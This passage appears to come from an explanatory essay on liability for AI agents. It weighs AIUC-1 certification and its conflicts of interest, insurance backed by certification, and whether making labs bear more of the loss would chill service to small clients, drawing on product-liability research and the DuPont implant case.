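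Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A certificate for a lab's standard agent might therefore be weak evidence about one its engineers built for a single landlord. The housing company should ask whether the audit covered its own harness and model version.

Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their credit. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC too. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC's stake as commission that depends on how the insurance performs, which is a weaker incentive than AIUC would have if it paid the claims itself.

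The voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to the same article, but this is the seller's account of how much testing it does. It would be more useful to know whether certified agents lead to fewer claims than similar uncertified ones, and AIUC-1 is probably too new for anyone to tell.

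Certification could also reward safe agents with access instead of cheaper insurance. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that act inside people's accounts on digital platforms. In the model, an agent's maker spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm. Under the paper's proposal, a platform couldn't refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but could still block an uncertified one. The housing company could similarly let the agent write to its records only after the agent passes the tests.

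### Would labs charge more, or refuse risky clients?

The main objection to making labs bear more of the loss is that they would raise prices or stop serving the clients whose agents are most likely to fail.

The price increase is modest in the $12 million example. Raising the lab's cap from $2 million to $6 million adds $0.24 million (4% of its $6 million fee) to its expected costs, including testing. The housing company's expected costs fall by $0.52 million, so it is $0.28 million better off even if the lab passes on the whole increase.

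That assumes the lab can estimate the risk. If it can't tell a careful client from a careless one, it may charge both the same or refuse anyone who looks risky. Small clients without technical staff would probably lose out first.

Component suppliers have left risky markets before. In the early 1990s, several large chemical companies stopped selling materials to makers of medical implants after lawsuits over implants that contained those materials. DuPont had been sued over jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of its Teflon. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that the suppliers' increased liability risk greatly reduced patenting of new implants. Congress gave such suppliers broad protection from liability in 1998.

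The DuPont case is a serious warning for labs that only sell access to a model. It is less relevant to a lab that sends engineers, because such a lab has more control over how its product is used. DuPont had little control over how surgeons and implant makers used a few cents' worth of plastic, while the lab can refuse to launch an agent that can close inspections without a certificate. The lab also earns $6 million from the client, which gives it a good reason to stay and fix the problem.

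Other evidence suggests that moderate liability can encourage better products. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that higher liability costs generally went with more spending on product research, except where those costs were very high. OpenAI has also accepted more liability without leaving a market, since its terms for federal agencies lift its liability cap for injuries caused by its negligence. But the government is an unusually attractive customer, with much more to offer than a small landlord.

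Insurers' behaviour supports both sides. Many are excluding AI from their policies because they can't price the risk, and labs facing greater liability might similarly refuse clients. But new insurers are entering the market to sell the cover that others have dropped, so another supplier might accept a landlord that one lab refused. Whether the landlord's tenants would be safer depends on how well that supplier tests its agents and whether it could pay if one failed.
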